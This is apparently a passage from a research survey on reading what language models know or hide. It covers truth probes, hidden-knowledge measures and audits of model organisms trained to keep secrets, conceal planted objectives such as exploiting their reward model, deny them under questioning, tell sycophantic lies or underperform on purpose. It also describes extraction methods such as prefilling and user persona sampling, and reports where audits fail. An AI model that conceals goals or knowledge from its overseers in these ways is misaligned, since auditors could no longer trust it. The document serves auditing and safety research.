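*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) shows that the loss isn't specific to truth. A probe can have zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. The probe gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 when the feature is present, and the reverse when it is absent. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe could represent every such feature or that training would find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens in practice.

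Researchers gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of them separated the two words perfectly instead. In a more realistic version, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from an expert called Alice. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. This resembles the failure that Christiano, Cotra and Xu feared, in which a reporter gives someone else's view instead of the model's knowledge.

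Farquhar and colleagues also cite Scott Emmons's calculation that principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the direction along which data vary most, was 97–98% as effective in the original experiments. This suggests that the logic built into the loss contributed little. Most of the success came from comparing "Yes" and "No" texts, and from the fact that truth was the most prominent difference between them after normalisation removed the effect of the final word. If another difference is more prominent, the method is likely to find that instead.

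Levinstein and Herrmann raised related objections in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) summarises them. Neither the method of Burns and colleagues nor the supervised probes of Azaria and Mitchell worked well on negated sentences in their tests. The supervised probes were more than 80% accurate on a set of common facts, but accuracy fell to 40–60% when the researchers added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that many properties other than truth are logically consistent. For example, what most Westerners believe is close enough to consistent to satisfy the loss used by Burns and colleagues.

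*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) normalises the activations within clusters, because the most prominent remaining feature may not be knowledge. If the "Banana" prompts form one cluster and the "Shed" prompts another, this should remove the difference between them. It seems much less likely to help with a more subtle confusion, such as between what the model knows and what the typical author of its training text would think, because these might agree on almost every statement. Another response is to add more logical requirements, such as consistency between "A and B" and each of its parts. But a complete description of a fictional world is consistent too, so logic alone cannot pick out beliefs about the real world.

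### Criteria for belief

Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model can't collect winnings, and that it's unclear whether it would care about them. They therefore look for beliefs inside the model, as a representation that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses to produce its output. They propose four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

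The first is accuracy: the representation should be mostly right about questions on which the model ought to have true beliefs, since true beliefs are supposed to help explain why models perform so well. Herrmann and Levinstein also suggest including claims no model could know, such as "The Milky Way has an even number of stars." A probe that gave a confident reading on such claims would not be measuring reasonable belief. Accuracy cannot be enough by itself, because researchers can check it only on settled questions, where truth correlates with other properties, such as being easy to verify online.

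Coherence requires the probe's reading to follow the rules of probability and to stay about the same when a statement is reworded. If the probe gives "Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk" a probability of 0.9, the negation should get about 0.1, and "The Boardwalk hosted the first Oasis gig" should get about 0.9. Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. This is partly a practical requirement, since a probe that works only for music can't help an auditor find out what a model knows about pathogens. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that many philosophical accounts of belief don't require uniformity.

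The last criterion is use, meaning that the model should rely on the representation as one would rely on a belief. For example, suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If a researcher pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model recommends a newspaper instead, the representation plausibly works as a belief.

This is harder to test when nobody knows how the model uses its beliefs, since true beliefs help a deceptive model as well as an honest one. Suppose the withholding model avoids whichever answer it takes to be true. Pushing its representation of "Oasis" towards false could then make the model more likely to say "Oasis", and a researcher who expected the answer to get worse would misread the result.

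Belief also has to allow for error. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss Harding's earlier criteria, which require that a representation could in principle misrepresent. They treat this as part of use, since a model that represents truth can also mark a false statement as true. The requirement is still a helpful check on probes trained with correct answers. If the untaught model has picked up the mistake that the Stone Roses played first at the Boardwalk, a probe for its beliefs should classify that mistake as true. A probe that always matched the facts, including facts the model had never seen, would be measuring something other than the model's beliefs.

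### How far truth probes generalise

Researchers have tested coherence and uniformity by training a truth probe on one kind of statement and trying it on another. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reported that such probes generalised well, but Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) note in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that the probes generalised better to simple logical changes to a statement than to broad question sets such as TriviaQA.

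Poulis and colleagues studied four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using six sets of statements about cities and three of arithmetic. They trained a probe at every layer, whereas earlier studies usually chose one. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect from layer 4. But from layers 4 to 10, its AUC on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia" was close to 0, meaning it ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. A probe that had learned whether the city and the country belong together would behave this way. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe did well on both forms.

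This partly answers Levinstein and Herrmann's objection, since a failure on negation at one layer does not mean that the model lacks a more general representation at another. Truth became readable at later layers for arithmetic and for statements that require counting cities than for simple facts. However, probes still generalised much worse when checking a statement took a few steps. Asking the model to judge whether the statement was correct also changed the direction the probe found, and could improve generalisation to factual statements. A truth direction therefore depends on the layer, the task and the prompt, and an auditor's report of one is incomplete without these details.

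In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tried a wider range of statements on Llama 3.3 70B: definitions, facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. Probes trained on one of these types worked well on the others. They also tested two kinds of lying. For sycophantic lies, they found questions on which the model changed its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. For the other kind, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user expected false statements and a true one counted as the lie.

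The probes had an AUC of only about 0.55 on both kinds of lying. For the pretend liar, a probe that still tracked literal truth should have scored near 0, because the labels reversed true and false. The probes had evidently stopped tracking either literal truth or what the user expected. The sycophantic cases are a greater concern for auditors, because in them the model gives up an answer it had chosen earlier. A probe trained on plain facts can miss the kind of concealment it is supposed to detect.

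Part of the cause seems to be the training that turns a base model into a chat assistant. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction detected sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70B model with an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.62 in the chat version. Ying and colleagues suggest that this training moves sycophancy further from the other kinds of untruth in activation space. They measured the distance with a version of the cosine that gives more weight to directions along which the test activations vary. For probes w_A and w_B and a covariance matrix Σ, it is

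w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B).

This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. It is less useful for predicting failures on a new kind of lie, because finding w_B requires labelled examples of that kind of lie.

When Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the types together, it did well on all of them. They conclude that a general truth direction exists, and that probes trained on one type usually fail to isolate it. They also found several directions at right angles to one another that each predicted truth across the types, so removing one would leave the information readable from the rest. They advise training detectors on the most varied data available and accepting that the detectors may still miss a new kind of deception.

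Ying and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these directions by steering Llama 3.1 8B as it answered 1,024 factual questions. Steering along directions specific to one type of statement raised the odds of the correct answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average, while steering along the general direction lowered them by about 7%. These effects are small, and factual questions may favour directions that come from factual statements. Ying and colleagues also suspect that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy. Still, the general direction, which best met the criterion of uniformity, did worse on use than the narrower ones. Herrmann and Levinstein allow for the possibility that a model keeps track of truth in a piecemeal way. They would say that such a model has beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of them for a probe to find.

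## Facts a model encodes but fails to produce

One way to test whether a probe adds anything to a model's output is to use it to select among the model's own answers. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tried this on Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open model. They sampled 30 answers to each question at temperature 1 and took the one that a linear probe rated most likely to be correct. The probe helped little on trivia questions that the model usually answered correctly. But accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points in some cases on questions where the model mostly gave a wrong answer, or gave a mix of a right and a wrong one.

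That experiment compared the probe with the temperature-0 answer, the most common answer and a random choice, but not with the model's output probabilities. Orgad and colleagues included those probabilities in a separate test of how well each method told right replies from wrong ones. On trivia questions, the probe had an AUC of 0.85 for Mistral, compared with 0.75 for the best output-based method. The lead was much smaller for Llama 3 8B Instruct, at 0.83 to 0.79. A probe trained on one of the study's ten datasets rarely beat the output-based methods on another unless the two datasets needed similar skills.

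### Knowledge as a ranking

Gekhman and colleagues turned this kind of result into a definition. They count a model as knowing a fact to the extent that it ranks right answers above plausible wrong ones. A scorer S gives each candidate answer a number. For one question q,

K = the share of pairs (a, ã) for which S(q, a) > S(q, ã),

where a is a correct answer and ã a plausible wrong one. The full definition averages K over all rewordings of the question. K resembles the AUC, but it compares answers to the same question only, so a scorer gets no credit for telling easy questions from hard ones. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if the scorer ranks every pair correctly and 0 otherwise.

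K depends on the scorer. An external scorer may use only the model's token probabilities, whereas an internal one may also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if

average K of one internal scorer > highest average K of any external scorer + Δ,

where Δ is a margin that rules out chance differences.

The study tested the chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Its external scorers were the probability of the whole answer, the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and the probability that the model judges the answer correct when asked. The internal scorer was a linear probe on the model's activations as it processes the question and a candidate answer. For each of roughly 1,700 questions, the researchers drew candidates from 1,000 samples and had a larger model from another family grade them. For 64% of the questions, the samples didn't include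 the reference answer, so the researchers added it to the candidates.

The question about the Volvo B58 bus shows how the scoring works. These are Gemma's scores for the six candidates:

| Candidate | Whole answer | Per token | Judged correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
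| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | 3/8 = 0.375 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 5/8 = 0.625 | 8/8 = 1 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. By whole-answer probability, "Volvo" scores higher than every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none, so three of the eight pairs are ranked correctly. Per token, "Volvo" also falls just behind "BMW Group", so K drops to 0.25. In the third column, "Volvo Buses" only ties with "BMW Group", which counts as a loss. Only the probe ranks all eight pairs correctly.

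A probe can reach a K of 1 without being confident. This one gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of 0.465 and "Volvo" only 0.080. As a yes-or-no classifier with a cut-off of 0.5, it would have rejected all six answers, including the two right ones.

In all 12 combinations of model and question type, the probe had a higher average K than the best external scorer. The average gap was 40% in relative terms, as it would be if the probe had a K of 0.7 and the best external scorer 0.5. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, because Llama was good at judging answers when asked. The probe's lead over the two scorers based on the probability of producing an answer was much larger.

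### Answers the model never gave

For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct. Yet when the researchers added the reference answer, the probe sometimes ranked it first. This happened in 9% of questions, according to the paper's introduction. A later section gives a figure of 7.2%, which covers cases where no sampled answer was correct, the model gave the reference answer a probability below 0.01, and K* was 1.

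The paper doesn't explain the difference between the two figures. The limit on probability can hardly explain it, because an answer with a probability of 1% has a 99.996% chance of appearing in 1,000 samples. More likely, the 9% includes questions where the model never produced the reference answer but did produce the same answer in other words. On the Volvo question, for example, Gemma produced "Volvo" but never "Volvo Buses". The 7.2% excludes these questions, so it is the better estimate of how often the probe recognised an answer that the model never gave in any form.

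This knowledge is of limited use to someone who doesn't already have the answer. Using the probe to choose among the samples gave the right answer 23.7% of the time, compared with 22.3% for choosing by whole-answer probability. When the researchers added reference answers that were missing from the samples, the probe's accuracy rose to 32.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from questions where a person had to supply the right answer before the probe could choose it.

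### Whether the probe had an unfair advantage

Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe in a way that rules out the possibility that it succeeds by detecting whether the model knows the subject. A probe trained on a model's answers to many questions, each labelled right or wrong, could learn to do this, because most right answers would come from questions the model knows and most wrong ones from questions it doesn't. That would not help it choose between "Volvo" and "BMW".

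To prevent this, they used questions that the model answered correctly at temperature 0. They paired each right answer with a wrong answer to the same question, sampled at a high temperature, so familiarity with the question can't distinguish the two. They also kept the test questions out of the training set and removed training questions that would have revealed who was married to whom in the test set.

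In these pairs, however, the correct answer is always the one the model prefers, so the probe might have learned to detect the preferred answer instead of the correct one. The test results count against this, because a probe that had learned only the model's preferences would have ranked the never-sampled answers near the bottom, as whole-answer probability did.

Another possible shortcut is harder to rule out. When a model doesn't know whom someone married, it may invent a name, whereas the reference answer is a real person's name. A probe that recognised real names could rank that answer first without linking it to the question. This can't have happened very often, because adding the reference answers raised accuracy by only about 8 points, even though more than half of the questions had no correct answer among the model's samples. Adding other people's spouses to the wrong answers would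 show how much the shortcut matters.

The external scorers are the bigger problem. The definition needs only one probe that does well, but that probe must beat every possible scorer that uses token probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues reported three such scorers, and any better one would shrink the gap between internal and external knowledge. They had also asked the models to state their confidence as a number, but dropped this method because it worked poorly in early trials. They didn't try to optimise the instructions for answering questions, and they used one wording of each question, although the definition calls for all rewordings.

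The difference between Gemma and Llama may be partly due to the prompts. Gemma doesn't accept a separate system prompt, which gives standing instructions before the user's message. For the question-answering prompt, the researchers first merged the system prompt with the user's message, but this "did not work well enough", so they wrote Gemma a new prompt. For the prompt that asked the model to judge an answer, they kept the merged version. If Gemma also handled that prompt badly, the prompt would explain part of its 57% gap.

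The probe also had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on 2,000 questions with labelled answers, while the external scorers were not trained on any. A fairer comparison would use a classifier trained on the same labels, with the probabilities of all possible next tokens as its input. The definition allows such a classifier, and it could be powerful. The step from the final activation to the token scores is usually linear, and the vocabulary is much larger than the activation, so the full list of probabilities keeps nearly everything that a linear probe could read from the last layer. If this classifier matched the probe, the knowledge would not count as hidden. If it did worse, the probe would have to be using information from earlier layers that the last layer had lost or made harder to read.

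### Encoding and recall measured from outside

Calderon and colleagues studied the same kind of failure without using activations. They drew 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models, collecting eight answers to each question. A model passed a question if more than half of its answers were correct, not counting those that were vague or only partly correct.

Their test for encoding asks whether the model can produce the fact in some context. It uses two tasks. In one, the model continues the Wikipedia text from just before the answer. In the other, it reads the same text and then a direct question. Passing either task is enough:

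encoded: g(q) > 0.5 for at least one encoding task q.

The test for knowing is much stricter. It removes the article and asks four questions, and the model must pass all of them:

known: g(q) > 0.5 for every question q about the fact.

The answer to the two direct questions is the item that comes later in the article, and the answer to the two reverse questions is the item that comes earlier. For a text that begins with Oasis and then mentions the Boardwalk, the direct question is where Oasis played its first gig, and the reverse question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. In each direction, one question is worded much like the article and the other is more conversational.

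By this measure, GPT-5 encoded 95% of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro 98%, though the later GPT-5.2 encoded only 92%. When they answered without reasoning first, GPT-5 failed to recall 33.7% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and Gemini 3 Pro 25.9%. These figures match the range of 26 to 34% in the paper's results section, but its introduction gives 25 to 33%.

This gap arises partly because a fact needs one success to count as encoded but four to count as known. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded. If these were the only questions, unrecalled facts would fall from 34% of the total to about 16%, which is still a substantial failure rate for facts the model can supply when it is shown the article.

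The encoding test could also overstate what a model encodes, because the article may help the model guess. Calderon and colleagues removed facts that seemed easy to guess and turned reasoning off during the test so that the models couldn't work out the answer in writing. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, passed for only 14% of the facts. This suggests that the articles seldom reveal the answer, although larger models are better at guessing.

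### Recognising an answer in reverse

Berglund and colleagues had earlier found that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B, which they called the reversal curse. One interpretation was that the model learns the link in only one direction. Calderon and colleagues found the same weakness in nearly all of the models they tested. GPT-5 passed both reverse questions for 74% of encoded facts, about 9 percentage points lower than for direct questions.

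The weakness disappeared when the models could choose from four answers. In this format, nine of the 13 did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. A model that had learned no link from the Boardwalk to Oasis should also have struggled to pick Oasis from a list. The models seem to have learned the link but fail to produce the name. This fits Gekhman and colleagues' finding that models were better at judging answers than at generating them.

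Rarity had a similar effect. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages, close to the 99.5% it encoded from the most-viewed fifth. But it recalled only 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

Calderon and colleagues compared two wordings of the questions in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference in any of them. An evaluator who only rephrases a direct question may therefore miss most of what a model has stored, even after many attempts. Restoring the text around a fact, or letting the model reason before it answers, is far more effective at drawing the fact out.

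### What reasoning recovers

Models trained to reason before answering recovered, by reasoning, 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. GPT-5 failed to recall 33.7% of all facts directly, and reasoning recovered most of these (21.5% of all facts). The same models recovered less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded.

Reasoning made these models right more consistently. More varied answers would not explain this, because they would only raise the chance that at least one is right. Calderon and colleagues think the text a model writes while reasoning mostly supplies context that helps it recall the stored fact, as the article did. They think it less likely that the models deduced the answers from other facts, because each question concerns a single fact and needs no chain of deductions. The evidence favours recall but doesn't prove it, since a model that hasn't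 stored a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to deduce it.

The smaller open models gained much less. Gemma 3 12B, which was prompted to reason but not specifically trained to, recovered about 18% of its failures. It is also the closest in size, among the models in the study, to those Gekhman and colleagues probed, so a method that brings out much of what GPT-5 has stored might do little for the models in which the probe found hidden knowledge.

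Calderon and colleagues nevertheless suggest that knowledge which seems reachable only through a model's activations may depend on context, and that the right prompt could bring it out. They question whether finding the facts a model fails to produce requires looking inside it, but they don't dispute that the model stores those facts. Three of them, including Gekhman, had also worked on the probing study.

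### A gap that better prompts did not close

Researchers did search for better inputs in one study of vision-language models, which take images as well as text. These models usually have a visual encoder, which turns the image into vectors, and a language model that uses those vectors to answer questions. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several open models with answers read directly from their visual encoders. The tasks included judging depth and finding the point in one picture that matches a marked point in another. The full models did far worse than their encoders and often scored close to chance.

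Fu and colleagues tested whether the visual information got lost on the way through the language model by reading the visual vectors at every layer. The accuracy was similar to that of the encoder alone, which suggests the information was not lost. They also tested whether bad prompts were the cause by adding 1, 5 or 10 vectors to the start of the input and training them to improve the answers. These vectors don't have to correspond to any words, so this searches a wider range of inputs than a person writing prompts could. It helped a little, and most of the benefit came from the first few vectors. Fine-tuning the language model helped most, more than fine-tuning the encoder or the part that connects the two.

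This is better evidence than the Volvo question that information can stay out of a model's answers despite a serious attempt to improve the input. However, the depth of a scene is information in the picture, not a stored fact. The encoder makes it easier to read, but the language model may never have learned to use it, and fine-tuning could have taught the model to do so. The untaught model in the Boardwalk example has a similar problem, except that here the missing piece is a skill.

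The language model isn't always the weak part of a vision-language model, either. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) disrupted how visual vectors draw on one another in three models and found that the language model could largely make up for the loss. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues report in *Too Late to Recall* that many vision-language models recall facts less well than the language models inside them. They argue that to answer a question about a picture, the model must first identify what the picture shows and then retrieve the fact. A model may therefore produce a fact when given a written name but fail to produce it when it has to get the name from a photograph.

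### What would decide the matter

The probing study and the behavioural study used different models and different facts, so their results don't show whether the probe finds anything that a good prompt would miss. A direct test would apply both methods to the same facts in the same open model. Researchers could start with the 7.2% of questions for which the probe ranked the right answer first but the model never gave it. They could then show the model encyclopedia text that stops just before the answer, ask the question in the other direction, and let the model reason.

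If the model produced most of these answers, Calderon and colleagues would be right about them, and a better black-box test could have found the knowledge. If it still failed to produce them, the case for hidden knowledge would be stronger, especially if trained input vectors and a classifier on the full token probabilities failed too. The result might well be mixed, with context helping Llama produce most of the facts and Gemma fewer.

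Both methods would need the same control, a set of facts that the model can't have learned. If the model correctly completed articles about events after its training, the context would be revealing the answers. If the probe ranked the right answers to questions about such facts highest more often than chance, it would be using a shortcut. To check whether the model uses what the probe reads, researchers could steer along the probe's direction while the model processes "BMW" as a candidate answer, and see whether the model's own judgement of that answer changes.

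Even if context clearly worked better, an evaluator who doesn't know the answer, or doesn't know which text the model learned it from, may have neither the right context nor the right candidate to offer. The article that brings out "Oasis" is easy to find because someone has already written it, and the probe can pick out "Volvo Buses" only if someone has put it on the list of candidates.

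## Secrets a model withholds, and how the two methods compare

Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, possibly because it couldn't, whereas the model in the Boardwalk example can write "Oasis" but doesn't. To study this kind of withholding, researchers use model organisms, which are models trained to keep a chosen secret, and score black-box and white-box methods on the same model. The scores are misleading if one method has an easier task or gets more help.

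### What makes a comparison fair

A fair comparison uses the same auditor, model and question for both methods, with a similar amount of tuning and computation for each. A researcher who keeps the best of 100 prompts but probes only one layer gives the prompting method an advantage. The final test should use different questions from the tuning, because the best of 100 prompts will look good partly by luck on the questions used to choose it.

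An auditor can guess some secrets from the text alone. If a model hints that its secret word goes with wedding rings and Olympic winners, a probe that finds "gold" adds nothing to what the auditor could guess from the hint. A comparison therefore needs a baseline in which the auditor sees only the prompt and the reply.

A detector with a high AUC can still raise too many false alarms. Suppose a company checks a million replies, of which 1,000 are deceptive. Its detector catches half of the deceptive replies and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It therefore produces 500 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, so fewer than one flag in 20 is right. Researchers should report what share of deceptive replies each method catches at a false-alarm rate low enough for the detector's intended use. In this example, that rate would have to be well below 1%.

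Whether an auditor should use both methods depends on how much their catches overlap, and even a fair comparison of how many each catches alone doesn't show that. Suppose a model withholds 100 answers, of which a text-based detector catches 80 and a probe catches 60. If the probe's 60 are all among those 80, adding the probe catches no more. If they include the 20 that the text-based detector missed, the two together catch all 100. In general, if two detectors catch shares a and b, flagging whatever either one flags catches a share between max(a, b) and min(1, a + b).

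False alarms add up in the same way. Two detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of honest replies may together flag 2%, and a single detector would also catch more if it could flag that many. What internals add is therefore

gain = share caught using text and internals − share caught using text alone,

with both shares measured at the same false-alarm rate. An evaluator who can afford only one method needs to know which is better alone. A developer who can already run both needs to know the gain.

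### Three kinds of secret-keeping model

Cywiński and colleagues met most of these conditions. Their first model, a version of Gemma 2 9B called Taboo, plays a guessing game. They trained it on 300 conversations in which an assistant gives hints about a word and 150 in which the assistant refuses to say it. The word appears nowhere in this data, so the model could learn it only from the hints. They made versions for "gold", "moon" and "cloud".

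The second model, built on Llama 3.3 70B, receives an instruction such as "reply in the Polish language" in Base64, a standard code that represents text as letters, digits and a few symbols. It follows the instruction but will not tell the user what the code means. The third, another Gemma 2 9B, has two versions, one that answers as though the user is always a woman and one that answers as though the user is always a man. In the training examples, the answer to a question about daily iron intake is 18 mg for the female version and 8 mg for the male one. If the user asks directly, the model denies knowing their gender.

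The researchers first checked that each model had learned its secret, since an auditor can't extract a secret the model never learned. They asked Taboo for hints about a word, without specifying which, gave the second model coded instructions it had not seen in training, and gave the third 400 two-choice questions whose answers depend on the user's gender. Each model scored far higher than its version without secret training, and about as high as that version did with the secret in its prompt.

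The auditor was a smaller language model, because whoever audits the most advanced systems will probably have to use models weaker than the ones they examine. Gemma 3 4B had one guess at Taboo's word and one at the user's gender. Llama 3.1 8B had five guesses at the coded instruction, and only the best one counted. The researchers chose Llama because it can't decode Base64 by itself. They always told the auditor what kind of secret to look for.

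In two of the black-box methods, the auditor begins a message and the model completes it. In prefilling, the auditor starts the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:". In user persona sampling, the auditor starts the user's next message, and the model continues it as if it were the user. A third method fills the prompt with examples of an assistant giving away other people's secrets, and a fourth raises the sampling temperature.

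The white-box methods gave the auditor lists of words or descriptions drawn from one middle layer. These lists came from the logit lens, from the features of a sparse autoencoder, or from comparing the activation with the vectors that represent individual words at the model's input. The researchers also tried fuzzing, which adds random noise to the activations in the hope of disrupting whatever stops the model from revealing the secret.

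On ordinary requests, such as asking Taboo for a hint, the white-box lists usually raised the auditor's success rate above the text-only baseline. Lists taken the same way from a model without the secret gave no benefit, except for the Base64 model, whose base version could already decode some of the instructions. The auditor was therefore probably reading the secret itself from the lists, rather than just benefiting from extra words on the subject. The researchers didn't try the completion methods on these requests.

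The comparison used direct demands for the secret, which the models usually refuse. The completion methods succeeded more than 90% of the time for the coded instruction and the user's gender. The white-box lists beat the baseline but did worse than the completion methods. A model can refuse a demand without using its secret, so the secret was present in the activations only some of the time. Fuzzing, high temperature and the long prompt full of examples achieved little.

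Success depended heavily on the wording of the opening. In tests on separate questions, ten openings for the gender model succeeded between 45% and 88% of the time, and the researchers kept the best. They also tuned the white-box methods, but for the Base64 model they had to use layer 50, the only layer with a public sparse autoencoder. The small auditor struggled with long lists, which can run to 200 entries, so the researchers split its work into several steps. A stronger auditor might extract more information from the same activations.

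Both methods relied on knowing what kind of secret to expect. An auditor would be unlikely to write "The gender I've concluded for you is:" without already suspecting that the model had concluded something about gender. The researchers likewise chose to read the gender model's activations at words such as "I" and "my". Both methods would be harder to use in an audit without such a clue.

### Why the secret leaks in another role

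In the first version of their paper, Cywiński and colleagues reported that white-box methods did best on Taboo. In the latest version, completion methods do best in all three settings. The first version already contained a likely reason why the white-box lead would not last. Taboo's training had made one English word so improbable that the model did not write it even after the opening "What I'm hiding is:", and none of the ten openings tested produced it. The completion methods did notably better when the researchers asked for the word in another language, so the white-box methods had only outperformed a poor choice of prompt.

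Marks, Treutlein and colleagues suggested in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) why having a model complete the user's message can reveal a secret. A chat model processes a conversation as one text with markers for whose turn it is, and it can continue the user's turn as well as the assistant's. The examples that train it in secrecy show only the assistant refusing, so they make the secret less likely to appear in the assistant's turn but may have little effect on the user's.

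Prefilling probably works for a related reason. Refusals tend to come in the first few words of a reply, as in "I'm sorry, but", and a prefilled opening that promises the secret takes the reply past that point. But the same weights produce both the user's and the assistant's turns, so the effects of training on one can spread to the other. This may be why the English word "gold" in Taboo was also hard to elicit through the user's turn.

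### Audits for hidden behaviour

Auditors of commercial models often have to check for unwanted habits without knowing which ones to look for. To test whether people can do this, Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. This is encouraging for audits with deep access, but it doesn't show how much examining the model's internals helped, because the training data may have mattered more. The same people also can't repeat the exercise once they know the objective.

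In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the teams with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which can start afresh each time. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic. They trained half of the models on example conversations and half on 40,000 invented documents describing the behaviour.

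Many of these models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The milder secrecy training used example replies that did not reveal the behaviour. The stricter kind also penalised the original confessions. The researchers made 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of teaching them, and two kinds of secrecy training. Claude investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It named ten possible behaviours at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if one of them was right.

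Claude could always chat with the model and write its system prompt, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. Besides prefilling and user persona sampling, the black-box tools included text completion, in which the model continues raw text without turn markers, and summaries from Petri, a program that automatically runs long test conversations. Three tools had a second version in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results.

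| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with helper | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with helper | 51.6% |
| The same three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

White-box tools never matched the best black-box ones. They helped most on models that had learned from documents and had the milder secrecy training, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stricter secrecy training, Claude's success rate was 3 to 4 percentage points lower with white-box tools than with chat alone. The two most useful white-box tools were activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, and steering along a direction taken from confessions. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped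 little.

Extra information can lower an auditor's success because the auditor has to decide which leads to follow. When the researchers steered models towards honesty, the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and Claude investigated those. A sparse autoencoder found features for competitive programming problems in a model that cheats on programming tests, but Claude then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Claude also left good tools unused. In two-thirds of the runs where it had text completion without the helper, Claude never used the tool.

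White-box tools did help in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing particular laws. Claude found this in 1 of 16 runs by chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 with each of two black-box tools. The sparse autoencoder showed features about regulation and criticism of government. For the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers, no white-box tool helped, but user persona sampling with the helper succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. When the model wrote the user's side, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, even when it had been trained to predict only the assistant's messages in conversations.

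The black-box tools led because of the helper, without which they did no better than chat. The white-box tools that read activations used a fixed set of 50 general prompts, so they lacked the varied inputs that made the black-box tools work. A fairer test would also read activations on the helper's prompts. The researchers developed their tools on models with the milder secrecy training, which may be one reason some tools failed on the other models. Because all 56 models had a planted behaviour, the success rates don't show how often Claude would report one in a model that had none.

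On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stricter secrecy training, 9 of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none did more than 2.1 points better. For anyone worried about a model that conceals things well, this result matters more than the ranking. The two studies that favour completion methods share three researchers, and both trained their secrets in by narrow fine-tuning, so they are not independent evidence. As a contrast, Sheshadri and colleagues cite blind tests of models that underperform on purpose, in which black-box access was not enough.

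### Detecting concealment from text

An auditor who can't find the secret might still detect that a model is hiding one. Pacchiardi and colleagues reported that a model's answers to a fixed set of yes-or-no questions could reveal whether it had just lied. In a 2024 workshop paper, *Eliciting Black-Box Representations from LLMs through Self-Queries*, Sam and Finzi described a similar method for predicting whether a model's answers were correct. They reported that it often outperformed a linear classifier on the model's hidden states.

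The full version, by Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, puts about 50 follow-up questions to a model after it has answered, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" For each follow-up question q_j, the researchers record

z_j = P(yes | question, answer, q_j),

and train a linear classifier on these numbers to predict whether the answer was right. The model's replies needn't be honest or even sensible. They only have to differ between right and wrong answers.

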